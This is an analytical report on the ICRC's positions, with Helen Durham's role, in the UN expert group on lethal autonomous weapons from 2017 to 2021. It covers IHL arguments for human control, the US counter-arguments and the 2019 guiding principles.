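# Helen Durham and the ICRC's statements in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2021

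## The expert group, the ICRC and Helen Durham's part

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments first discussed such weapons in the UN Human Rights Council, and in 2014 they began informal meetings on them under a weapons treaty. From November 2017 these talks continued in a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group, or GGE). The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that assists victims of war and promotes the law protecting them, took part and asked states to agree on limits. Helen Durham, an Australian lawyer, was its Director of International Law and Policy from 2014 to 2022. ICRC specialists on the subject worked in her department, but the ICRC issued its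 statements to the group in its own name.

### A treaty that runs on consensus

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1980 and in force since December 1983. The ICRC's *Meeting of the State Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2016) gives the convention's two aims as protecting civilians from weapons with indiscriminate effects and sparing combatants weapons that cause excessive suffering. The convention itself contains only general provisions, while separate protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept a minimum number.

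The parties can add protocols. They adopted the one on blinding lasers in 1995, nine years after Sweden and Switzerland began to push for it. The ICRC had done preparatory work in four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol.

The treaty's member states, called the High Contracting Parties, decide by consensus rather than by vote. The chair puts a text to the room, and it passes only if no party objects. The expert group needs consensus to make a recommendation, and the High Contracting Parties need it again to act on that recommendation. A state can block a protocol even though it would have been free not to join it.

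One argument for working by consensus is that it keeps the states that build the weapons in the negotiation, but it also lets those states hold the negotiation up. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a ban, complained that Russia and the United States had repeatedly blocked the start of treaty talks by calling regulation premature. In 2021 the group could not even agree on how to record its discussions, so a summary by the chair went into an annex instead.

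### Nine sessions in five years

The expert group grew out of three informal meetings, held once a year from 2014 to 2016. At the last, in April 2016, the ICRC urged states to use that December's review conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years to take stock, to direct future work towards where the limits on autonomy should lie. The conference set up the expert group but did not commit it to any limits. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the process, describes the group's task as building on the earlier meetings.

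The group first met on 13–17 November 2017. It met again in April and August 2018 and in March and August 2019. In 2020 it met in September, but the pandemic delayed further meetings, and it finished that year's work only in April 2021, without agreeing on a substantive report. It met three more times in 2021, on 3–13 August, from 24 September to 1 October, and on 2–8 December. The last session ended five days before the next review conference opened.

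Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired the early sessions. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired in 2019, and Marc Pecsteen, a Belgian ambassador, chaired in 2021. ICT4Peace (2019), a Geneva foundation that attended, counted the March 2019 session as the seventh CCW meeting on autonomous weapons.

### What the ICRC could do in the room

The ICRC is not a state, so it cannot be a High Contracting Party. It could attend because the group is "open-ended". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that this allows states outside the treaty to come as observers and international organisations to take part. The *Report on Activities* (2020) of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counts 91 countries as attending the November 2019 meeting of the High Contracting Parties. It lists the ICRC separately, alongside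 a UN research institute and the Campaign itself.

The ICRC could speak and circulate papers, but the group decided by consensus rather than by vote, and the ICRC could neither join a consensus nor withhold one. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a record by a disarmament programme that follows the talks, often lists the ICRC among the states, as on 10 April, when it spoke between Japan and Pakistan. But it lists no ICRC intervention on the last two days of the August session, when delegations argued over the text of the report. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists the ICRC on the first two days of the December session and on none of the remaining three. The pattern was not fixed, since its *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records an ICRC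 speaker commenting on the draft conclusions in August 2019. Still, the ICRC's influence depended on persuasion, and most of that had to happen before the drafting began.

The ICRC has no vote in the expert group, but its mandate gives it a hearing. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes that mandate as being to "promote and strengthen" international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict is fought and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. In *Stay In Command* (2021), an interview with the Australian disarmament organisation SafeGround, ICRC adviser Neil Davison explained how the ICRC applies this mandate to weapons. Its staff look at the likely harm to civilians and to fighters who are out of the fight, and at whether the weapon or its use is compatible with IHL. There is little evidence from the field about new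 technologies, so staff have to estimate the foreseeable effects. Davison warned that claims about what new weapons can do often turn out to be wrong in practice.

### The terms of the argument

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the last informal meeting, proposed "autonomous weapon system" as an umbrella term for any weapon with autonomy in what the ICRC calls the critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. The term covers a fixed gun that fires at whatever matches its sensor settings, however simple its software. It does not cover an aircraft that navigates by itself if a person has to pick the target.

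This definition is deliberately broad. It includes weapons that armed forces already use, such as air defences with an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, and the ICRC wanted states to learn from how militaries control them. It also omits the word "lethal", which is in the expert group's title; Davison told SafeGround that the ICRC does not use the word. The person who activates any of these weapons "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" (ICRC, 2021), or the precise time or place of the strike.

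Three rules of IHL on attacks recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires an attacker to target only legitimate military objectives, never civilians or combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require an attacker to take steps to spare civilians, including cancelling or suspending an attack when circumstances change. All three rules require a judgement about a particular attack in its setting, which is the starting point of the ICRC's legal case.

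The ethical side of that case rests on two phrases from the Martens clause, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. It provides that where no treaty covers a situation, people in war remain protected by custom and by these two standards. States put a version of it into the preamble of the CCW, so the ICRC was citing language that every party to the treaty had already accepted. The principles of humanity concern the regard owed to people as human beings, even in war; Davison called them "sort of where ethics meets the law". The dictates of the public conscience refer to what the public finds tolerable. In 2016 the ICRC pointed to deep discomfort among states, experts and the public with weapons beyond human control. It suggested that humanity might require keeping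 decisions to kill in human hands, whether or not the weapons were lawful. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much legal force the clause has by itself.

### Durham's department and the people who spoke

Durham worked for the Red Cross in Australia and the Pacific for most of the time from 1996 until she moved to Geneva in 2014. She was the first woman and the first Australian to serve as director, and she left in 2022 because the ICRC limits directors' terms. In an interview with LSJ, an Australian lawyers' magazine, she said her department had 400 experts around the world. The magazine mentions 150 lawyers and 100 former military officers, along with policy makers and diplomats. She said her job involved "a lot of representation work and a lot of chairing", sometimes with 200 diplomats in the room, and that she spent about half her time in the field. Her particular focus, she said, was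 the laws of war and gender.

The ICRC's arms specialists appear to have had at least one layer of management between them and Durham. SafeGround introduced Davison in March 2021 as a senior adviser in the department of international law and policy, and an ICRC podcast places him in the Legal Division. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the report of a workshop held that February, gives his unit as Arms and Conduct of Hostilities and names Cordula Droege as head of the Legal Division. These titles suggest that the unit was part of the Legal Division, which was part of Durham's department.

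It is harder to establish who wrote the statements. The heading of the ICRC's statement of 27 March 2019 gives only the institution's name. The speakers' lists identify most delegates only as "Mr." or "Ms.". In April 2018 the ICRC's speaker was a woman on three days and a man on two others, and on 3 August 2021 a man and a woman both spoke for it under the same agenda item, so several people shared the work. A "Ms." in these lists is not evidence that the speaker was Durham, but it does not rule her out.

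A few staff do appear by name, mostly at some distance from the statements themselves:

- Knut Dörmann sat on an expert panel for the ICRC at the August 2018 session.
- Kathleen Lawand, as head of the arms unit, presented the ICRC's views to a London meeting in April 2016, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*.
- Davison published an article on the ethical basis for human control on 3 April 2018, six days before the expert group met.
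- Maya Brehm was an ICRC legal adviser by February 2022, and Brehm (2023) addressed CCW parties in that capacity. She had no hand in the ICRC's contribution to the first session, though: the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation & Twitter Handles* (2017) has her there with Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation.

No known ICRC statement to the expert group bears Durham's name, although the ICRC often named senior figures who gave addresses. Durham spoke on cluster munitions under her own name and title in *ICRC Statement to the Seventh Meeting of States Parties* (2017). Peter Maurer, as ICRC president, presented its new position on autonomous weapons in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* (2021), and addressed that December's review conference in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021). Durham most likely left the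 expert group to her specialists. Her title does not show whether she approved their texts, rewrote them or never saw them, so the wording of the statements is attributed here to the ICRC.

### What Durham said in her own name

Durham's own remarks on autonomous weapons are few, and those that can be dated fall in the second half of 2019. On 11 August, in a Voice of America report on the 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, Lisa Schlein (2019) paraphrased her as listing autonomous weapons, cyber warfare and artificial intelligence among several new threats. The direct quotations in the report are about other things.

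Durham's fullest text is *Black Magic* (2019), an article published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 September 2019. It probably grew out of a keynote of the same title, which the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019) announced for 17 June. The dragons in the title stand for new weapons. Durham had been watching *Game of Thrones*, in which dragons burn a crowded city without distinguishing civilians from combatants, and she wrote that the scene made her think about "the power of new weapons and the degree of human control".

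She then turned to policy, writing that international discussions were about limiting autonomy in weapons so that humans keep control of decisions to use force and responsibility for them. She worried that an arms race in military AI would put new systems into use before anyone had fully considered the risks. AI should "augment – not replace – human judgment in armed conflict", she wrote, and the ICRC continued to call for internationally agreed limits.

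These sentences show that Durham publicly supported the ICRC's position, but they are weaker evidence that she helped shape it. She writes "I" about the dragons and "we" or "the ICRC" about the policy, and her call for a "human-centered" approach echoes the title of an ICRC paper of 6 June 2019 listed in the article's further reading. Under the blog's disclaimer, posts are not ICRC positions unless marked as such. So the article is hers, but much of its policy content is the ICRC's, and it was not a submission to the expert group.

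In December 2019, she and Kosuke Onishi previewed an international Red Cross conference on the ICRC's blog. Autonomous weapons came up again in one line, about a session on the need to understand new tools and their humanitarian consequences. Her author page, the ICRC's *Helen Durham*, lists articles on cyber operations, the nuclear ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty, but none devoted to autonomous weapons. When she looked back on her career for LSJ, she picked out the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a highlight and did not mention autonomous weapons.

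## How the ICRC derived a need for human control

The ICRC inferred a requirement for human control from the IHL rules on attacks, which do not contain those words. It set out its reasoning in statements and papers between November 2017 and June 2020. It also made a separate ethical argument, which would apply even to a weapon whose use always complied with the law.

### From the rules on attacks to human control

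The ICRC's legal argument starts with the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. In its opening statement of November 2017, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it pointed out that the rules on attacks apply to them. They cannot transfer their duties or accountability to a machine or computer program.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all require these people to judge the particular attack. Whether a building is a military objective can depend on who is using it that day, and whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is nearby and what the strike would achieve. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser in Canberra, wrote in *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, that these are value judgements about a specific situation, which numbers and technical indicators cannot settle. The situation can change within days, and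 on 26 March 2019 the ICRC told the expert group that people must make these judgements "reasonably proximate in time to the attack".

With most weapons, the user chooses the specific target. A cruise missile may take a long time to arrive, but its user has chosen what it should hit and when. The user of an autonomous weapon system instead supplies a description of the target and limits on where and when the weapon can strike. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives the example of a weapon that attacks armoured vehicles matching a technical signature, within a set number of square kilometres, at some point in the next minutes or hours. Its user intends to hit vehicles of that kind but has not chosen a particular one. The ICRC compared this to landmines, because soldiers who lay a mine know where it is but not who will set it off or when.

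The user makes the legal judgement when activating the weapon, but the weapon applies force later, perhaps after the facts have changed. The ICRC concluded that lawful use depends on the "continuing validity" of the user's initial assessments and assumptions. The risk of a violation grows with the time between activation and strike, and with how changeable the surroundings are. In the ICRC's view, IHL therefore requires at least enough human control to connect a commander's decision to the outcome of a specific attack. *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, the ICRC's opening statement of April 2018, added that a weapon beyond human control "would be unlawful by its very nature".

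This reasoning shows convincingly that a judgement can go out of date, but not how fast. The speed depends on the weapon and the place, and the ICRC never claimed to have a general figure for it.

### Supervision, predictability and operational constraints

The ICRC listed the elements of control in one sentence of its November 2017 statement. Its statement of 26 March 2019 explained what each element would require.

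The ICRC began with human supervision and the ability to intervene. An operator has to watch both the weapon and the target area, and may have to do so constantly. The operator also needs a physical or communication link to change the weapon's targeting criteria or cancel the attack, and enough time to use it.

The legal basis is a duty to cancel or suspend attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party must do everything feasible to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC regards this as customary law too, which matters because the United States has not joined the protocol. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. If an army sends out a weapon with no communication link, nobody can call it back, so one could argue that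 cancelling the attack was never feasible. The ICRC answered that using such a weapon would "likely be unlawful" wherever there is a reasonable likelihood of circumstances changing enough to make the attack illegal. It also asked states how they saw the problem.

Supervision has limits even when the link works. Operators trust machines too much, or lose track of what a system is doing just when they need to step in. Some air defences fire faster than a person can react, and the ICRC acknowledged that the operator may therefore be able to prevent only the next mistake.

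The next element is predictability and reliability. A weapon is reliable if it rarely fails, and predictable if its user knows how it will function in the circumstances and with what effects. The user needs this knowledge to judge whether an attack will be lawful, but no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. The ICRC said that IHL generally requires a high level of certainty, citing the rule that attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. It admitted that it was hard to say exactly how much predictability the law requires, and gave this as one reason for wanting states to agree on limits.

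It was much firmer about software that can "set its own goals, or learn, change or adapt its functioning after deployment". A weapon with such software in its critical functions would be unlawful, because the user's assessment at activation would immediately become invalid. The same problem undermines the legal review that states carry out before adopting a weapon, since the system in use is no longer the one the reviewers tested.

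This argument is strongest for a system that can change what it treats as a target and weaker for one that only recalibrates a sensor, but the ICRC's wording covers both. The ICRC's position is less clear on systems that stop learning before deployment. It called their algorithms generally unpredictable and impossible to verify properly in testing, and said a weapon "unpredictable by design" would be unlawful, but it stated the legal conclusion explicitly only for systems that keep changing after deployment.

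The remaining element is operational constraints on the weapon's task, targets, use of force and surroundings, and on how long it operates and how far it moves. Tightening them makes the consequences easier to foresee, but the ICRC thought that constraints without the other elements would keep the risk acceptable only "in the narrowest of circumstances".

Armed forces already apply many of these controls. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a SIPRI count of 49 existing systems that meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. They generally attack objects such as incoming missiles, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Most stay in one place, and users usually switch on the autonomous mode for limited periods.

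### A hypothetical radar search

Some existing loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, can find radars by their radio signature and strike them. A commander might send one to search 5 square kilometres for 20 minutes while an operator watches and can call it off, or to search 500 square kilometres for 10 hours with no supervision. The commander makes the same assumptions before either mission.

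| Assumption at activation | Short mission | Long mission |
|---|---|---|
| Anything with this signature is an enemy radar | Staff can check the known transmitters beforehand | New transmitters may appear, and old ones may change hands |
| Few civilians are near the radars | A recent look at the area probably still holds | People travel, flee and return over ten hours |
| Destroying a radar brings a military advantage | The operation is probably still under way | Troops may have moved on, or agreed a ceasefire |
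| Someone can stop the strike | The operator can, given a working link and enough time | Nobody can |

Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of exposure. It comes to about 1.7 square kilometre-hours for the short mission and 5,000 for the long one, or 3,000 times as much. Suppose that once in every 1,000 square kilometre-hours, something changes that makes it unlawful to strike a particular radar, such as displaced families camping around it. The commander should then expect 0.0017 such changes on the short mission and five on the long one. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 0.2% on the short mission and over 99% on the long one. The rate is invented, but the 3,000-fold difference in expected changes does not depend on it.

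On the long mission, the weapon may reliably match every signal and hit every radar it finds, but the commander can no longer predict what its strikes will do. The mission's surroundings matter as well as its size. The short mission could be unlawful if one of the radars stood beside a crowded hospital, while most of the assumptions might still hold on a long mission over open sea.

### The ethical argument

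In August 2017 the ICRC brought 14 outside experts to Geneva for two days to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. They included philosophers, roboticists and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Davison wrote the ICRC's report on the meeting, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*. It names five ICRC participants, and Durham is not among them.

The report sets out three connected concerns. One is human agency, meaning that people should make the decisions to kill, injure and destroy. Their reasons for activating a weapon have to connect directly with what it then does, so developing and activating it is not enough.

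Moral responsibility depends on that connection. Even if a weapon could recognise enemy combatants, which the ICRC thought highly doubtful, it would fire whenever the signature matched. A soldier could still choose not to shoot the same lawful target. Someone could later explain what caused the weapon to fire, but might be unable to say why the person it killed should have died in those circumstances.

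The argument from dignity is that it matters how people are killed, as well as whether they are. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told states in 2016 that autonomous weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones". On this view, such a killing wrongs even a combatant whom an enemy may lawfully kill.

The ethical concerns would remain however well the technology worked, but they also apply more readily to other weapons than the legal argument does. An artillery crew shelling an enemy position does not choose its individual victims either, so anyone making the ethical case has to explain why choosing a place and a time preserves enough human agency while choosing a target signature and a search area does not. The ICRC conceded that people disagree about how much agency is enough.

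The ICRC also looked at opinion polls as a possible sign of the public conscience. In an Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, published in 2017, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Opposition was lowest in India, China and the United States. The ICRC warned against equating public opinion with the public conscience. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what an autonomous weapon is.

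In April 2018 the ICRC raised these concerns in the expert group. It said they might rule out weapons that target people directly, an idea it turned into a proposal in 2021. Otherwise it treated ethics and the law as parallel grounds for human control. *Autonomous control is human control*, a guest post on the ICRC's law blog, questions this parallel. It suggests that if the ethical arguments succeed, a minimum of human involvement could be a separate requirement from control over the weapon. That seems right, because limiting a weapon's effects and having a person decide to kill are different aims, and a weapon could meet one without the other.

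### The later papers

In November 2018 the ICRC submitted a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, to the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties. It presented the three elements that the ICRC would explain the following March. The content was not especially new, but the paper was timely because the parties were about to renew the expert group's mandate, and the ICRC wanted the group to concentrate on the type and degree of human control needed.

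The technical paper of August 2019 drew on a June 2018 meeting with robotics and AI specialists, which Amandeep Singh Gill, then chair of the expert group, attended. The ICRC used the paper to distinguish two senses of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if the user knows the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if the user knows what will result. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, since users often cannot tell how the software reached its output. The paper also showed that industry standards for aircraft autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars include demands for supervision and operating limits similar to those made by humanitarians.

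The paper expressed doubt that anyone could use these weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The ICRC's short version for the expert group is dated 20 August 2019, the first day of a two-day session, so it had little time to affect that year's conclusions.

The joint report with SIPRI was more practical. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the ways of exercising control into three groups:

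- Limits on the weapon itself, such as what it may target, where and for how long it operates, and whether its user can deactivate it.
- Control of the surroundings, for example by using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- Arrangements that let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

Predictability, previously an item on the list, has become the list's purpose, because the measures reduce unpredictability or compensate for it. The change was an improvement, since a commander can fence off an area or set a timer but cannot order a weapon to be predictable. Users must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires. The authors took sole responsibility for these views, so the report does not state the ICRC's official position. In the acknowledgements, they thank Lawand and Brehm as reviewers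 and do not mention Durham.

### The American objection

The United States wrote the fullest case against making human control a legal requirement. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) accepts the ICRC's starting point that the rules impose duties on combatants and not on machines. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records that the American delegation presented this paper on the morning of 26 March, hours before the ICRC explained its three elements.

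The United States stated in *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020) that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". On the American account, IHL requires distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and control can help a commander follow these rules but is not an end in itself.

The United States preferred to speak of human judgment rather than human control. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human ..." when they use force. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) illustrates the difference with an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively approves each strike it recommends. The operator has control but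 exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, an air force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground removes control from the pilot but does what the pilot wants. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and for some missile defences it may mean less human involvement.

The 2019 paper also addressed the case that most troubled the ICRC, in which the commander does not know the specific target when activating the weapon. The United States noted that anti-tank mines already work this way and that armies can use them lawfully. A commander can respect distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and using a weapon that reliably does so. For proportionality, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says the commander should consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating. Feasible precautions could include warnings,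 monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

The United States argued that autonomy could even make compliance easier. Its *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) describes guided weapons that need fewer or smaller warheads, software that spots civilians in surveillance video, and defences that shoot down incoming rockets, giving troops time to consider their response. The Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, for example, survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

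Much of this evidence doesn't address the ICRC's concern about weapons that select their own targets. People chose the bridge as a target, and the bombs only hit it more accurately. Some of the examples involve weapons that select targets, such as the rocket defences and an anti-armour bomb whose submunitions seek out tanks. But the paper contains no measurements comparing civilian harm with and without autonomous target selection.

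### Where the two positions differ

In its ethics report, the ICRC had answered the argument about better results, citing an earlier American paper. It said that claims of reduced risk to civilians remained contentious without supporting evidence, and that precision depends on how people use a weapon. For example, a precise strike based on bad information still hits the wrong target.

The ICRC and the United States were closer on vocabulary than their statements suggested. The ICRC did not equate control with manual operation, and it shared the American worry about operators who approve strikes by reflex. Boulanin and colleagues argued that "control", "judgement" and similar terms all express the same wish to keep a human element in the use of force. The United States also recognised that facts can change after a weapon's activation. Its directive treats a strike as unintended if a ceasefire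 begins before the weapon strikes, even if someone had authorised the target.

The United States and the ICRC disagreed more seriously about when a person must make the legal judgement and how specific it must be. The United States would let a commander judge a class of possible targets in advance, provided the weapon is reliable and the precautions adequate. The ICRC wanted a person to make the judgement close in time to each strike, and usually wanted someone to be able to reverse it. Defina made this point when she wrote that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control in use.

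The best American argument is the comparison with mines, which shows that existing law permits some weapons whose users never choose the individual target. The comparison also supports the ICRC's case, because states wrote a CCW protocol with specific restrictions on mines rather than relying on the general rules alone. The United States opposed new standards for autonomous weapons, arguing that technology would soon make such standards obsolete.

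In a later SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) traced such disagreements to two readings of IHL. On the first, IHL regulates only the effects of attacks, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make certain judgements. They found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement is required. The American papers do not fully fit the first reading, because in them the United States insists that commanders make the legal judgements. Given the study's finding, the ICRC's requirement is a reasonable interpretation of the law but not settled law. It is most persuasive where circumstances are likely to change and nobody could stop the attack.

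The long radar mission would probably be unlawful over a populated region under the ICRC's test, because no one could call the weapon back. Under the American test, the commander would have to estimate the danger to civilians across 500 square kilometres for ten hours, and monitor the weapon if feasible. The commander would decide whether the mission was lawful, and an honest one might well also find it unlawful.

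## The 2019 guiding principles and the dispute over what should follow

The expert group works by consensus, so it could not settle whether IHL requires human control. Instead, it agreed on eleven short principles that the United States could accept and the ICRC could welcome. The High Contracting Parties endorsed them in November 2019. Delegations then argued about whether the principles should lead to a treaty or made one unnecessary.

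### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

The August 2018 session ran eight hours over and ended at 1:10 on a Saturday morning, according to ICT4Peace (2018). Many states had called for a treaty or a political declaration, but the group recommended only more talks in 2019 under its existing mandate. It also affirmed ten principles, listed in the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". In the summary, the chair called them an "early harvest" that the group could update as its work continued.

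The group updated the list once, in 2019. It inserted a principle on human-machine interaction as (c), so the old (c) to (j) became (d) to (k), and it dropped the word "possible". The eleven cover five subjects:

- Law and accountability: IHL applies fully to all weapons systems (a). Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine (b). States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control (d). They must also determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances (e).
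- People and machines: human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons is lawful (c).
- Security and risk: developers and buyers should consider hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists (f). They should also assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment (g).
- Attitudes to the technology: states should consider how it might help to uphold IHL (h). They should not describe it as if it were a person when they make policy (i), or hamper its peaceful uses (j).
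- The forum: the CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject (k).

Of the eleven guiding principles, only (b), (d) and (e) contain the word "must", and none prohibits a weapon or a way of using one. The principles exclude little. In the hypothetical ten-hour radar search with no supervision, an army could review the weapon's legality, test it, secure it against hackers and make a named officer answerable for it. Only (a) and (c) might then rule out the search, and both refer back to IHL, whose requirements were in dispute.

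### Principle (c) on human-machine interaction

Under principle (c), human-machine interaction should ensure that the potential use of a weapon complies with international law, and IHL in particular. This interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of the weapon's life cycle. Its amount and quality should depend on factors including the operational context and the capabilities of the weapons system as a whole.

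The idea of a life cycle came from a diagram that the chair showed in 2018, known as the "sunrise slide". It showed the stages of a weapon's life, from political direction and research through testing, deployment and use to an assessment afterwards. The chair also listed the wording that delegations preferred for the human role. The list's four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns could be combined into 192 phrases, such as "maintaining substantive human participation". The nouns included "control" and "judgment" but not "interaction".

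"Interaction" is a weaker requirement than "control". An engineer who tests a weapon's software interacts with it but does not control what it hits a year later. In its 2020 commentary on the principles, the United States proposed to implement principle (c) by engineering weapons to perform as anticipated, training their operators and giving them clear interfaces, including procedures for switching functions on and off. These measures would help an operator who was watching an attack, but they would not require anyone to watch it, whereas the ICRC's elements of control often would.

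Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 pointed out in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that principle (c)'s reference to operational context implies that some of the human-machine interaction must take place when people can consider that context. But the context could be as broad as the fact that a weapon will operate at sea. He thought the principle useful, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

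Principle (c) is also structured more like the American account of IHL than the ICRC's. It treats human involvement as a means of complying with the law, and leaves open whether the law requires any particular amount of it. Ethics appears only in the introduction to the list of principles, as one of the things that should guide the group's work.

### What "without prejudice" meant

The principles are not legally binding. According to the introduction, the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state could agree to the list without conceding anything about what should come next. Brazil could affirm that IHL applies and still argue that it was inadequate, while the United States could affirm the same principle and argue that IHL was enough. This made consensus easier to reach but less valuable.

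Some of the principles restate duties that states already have. Principle (e) concerns the review of new weapons, which Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. The United States has not joined the protocol and does not regard its review rule as customary law. It could still accept (e) because the principle refers to "States' obligations under international law" without specifying them. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of its own practice, and (e) gave it no new obligation to do so.

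### What the ICRC asked for in 2019

On 27 March 2019, between the adoption of the ten principles and the addition of the eleventh, the ICRC told the group that states had agreed in 2018 that "human responsibility – or control – must be retained". This was a generous reading, since principle (b) mentions responsibility but not control, and the chair's summary for 2018 records that some delegations had difficulties with the notion of human control.

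The ICRC said that IHL already limited autonomy in weapons but did "not provide all the answers". The law did not settle how much supervision a weapon needs, how far and how long it may operate, or how much unpredictability is tolerable. The debates had raised serious questions about whether the existing rules were clear enough, or whether states needed to clarify them or make new law.

The ICRC then asked whether a requirement for human control could take one of two forms. The first would require direct or remote human control over all weapons, which would generally exclude autonomous weapon systems, with specific exceptions. The second would require meaningful human control or judgment over all weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, and add specific prohibitions.

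The choice would determine who has to justify a weapon. Under a general exclusion, a navy would need an exception for its missile defences, and a state with a new system would have to argue for another. Under a control requirement with specific bans, the navy could keep its defences if crews controlled them well enough, and states would argue over how much control is enough. The short radar mission might pass that test even if the long one did not. The ICRC raised both designs as questions and recommended neither, but its proposals of May 2021 followed the second.

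The ICRC was less interested in a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning ones without supervision, predictability or limits in time and space. Many states had already said they did not intend to build such weapons and thought them almost certainly unlawful. The ICRC agreed that they were, but it wanted a standard that would also apply to weapons that armies had or were developing. That seems the better priority, since a ban on weapons that no state says it wants would have left most of the practical questions open.

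In November 2019 the High Contracting Parties met to endorse the principles. The ICRC's *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019) welcomed the group's report, and the new principle (c) in particular. But it also called for limits on both the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which armed forces use them, and put three questions to states:

- Is it legally and ethically acceptable to develop and use autonomous weapon systems designed to use force against people?
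- Is it acceptable to use systems designed to attack objects in areas where civilians and civilian objects are at risk?
- What limits should states set to address unpredictability, for example on tasks, duration and area, and should a person supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in real time?

In March the ICRC had mostly asked how much control was necessary, but by November it was also asking whether states should accept some weapons at all. It left states to decide the legal form of any limits, mentioning policies, standards and new binding rules as possibilities.

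### The four options

States had been debating the legal form since at least 2018. Digital Watch lists the four approaches that delegations compared on 27 March 2019.

| Option | What it would involve | Who promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binding prohibitions or restrictions, or a duty to keep human control over critical functions | Austria, Brazil and Chile, which proposed a negotiating mandate in 2018; the Non-Aligned Movement |
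| Political declaration | A non-binding statement that humans make the final decisions on force and keep control of the weapons | France and Germany |
| Guidelines, principles or a code of conduct | Agreed good practice, without new law | The United States came closest with its 2020 proposals; supporters of a declaration saw a code as a possible next step |
| Better national weapons reviews | Improving the legal checks that states make before adopting a weapon, and sharing how they do it | Argentina, Australia, and the Netherlands with Switzerland, all of which submitted papers on reviews |

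Support for the options overlapped. Some delegations wanted a declaration as an interim step towards a treaty, and a state could favour better reviews along with any other option. Australia, Britain and the United States thought existing law adequate, so it made sense for them to concentrate on reviews and good practice.

The ICRC did not choose among the four options in March 2019. It argued that states would need a common understanding of the type and degree of human control for any of them. It did reject reliance on reviews alone, calling them essential but "not a substitute" for internationally agreed limits.

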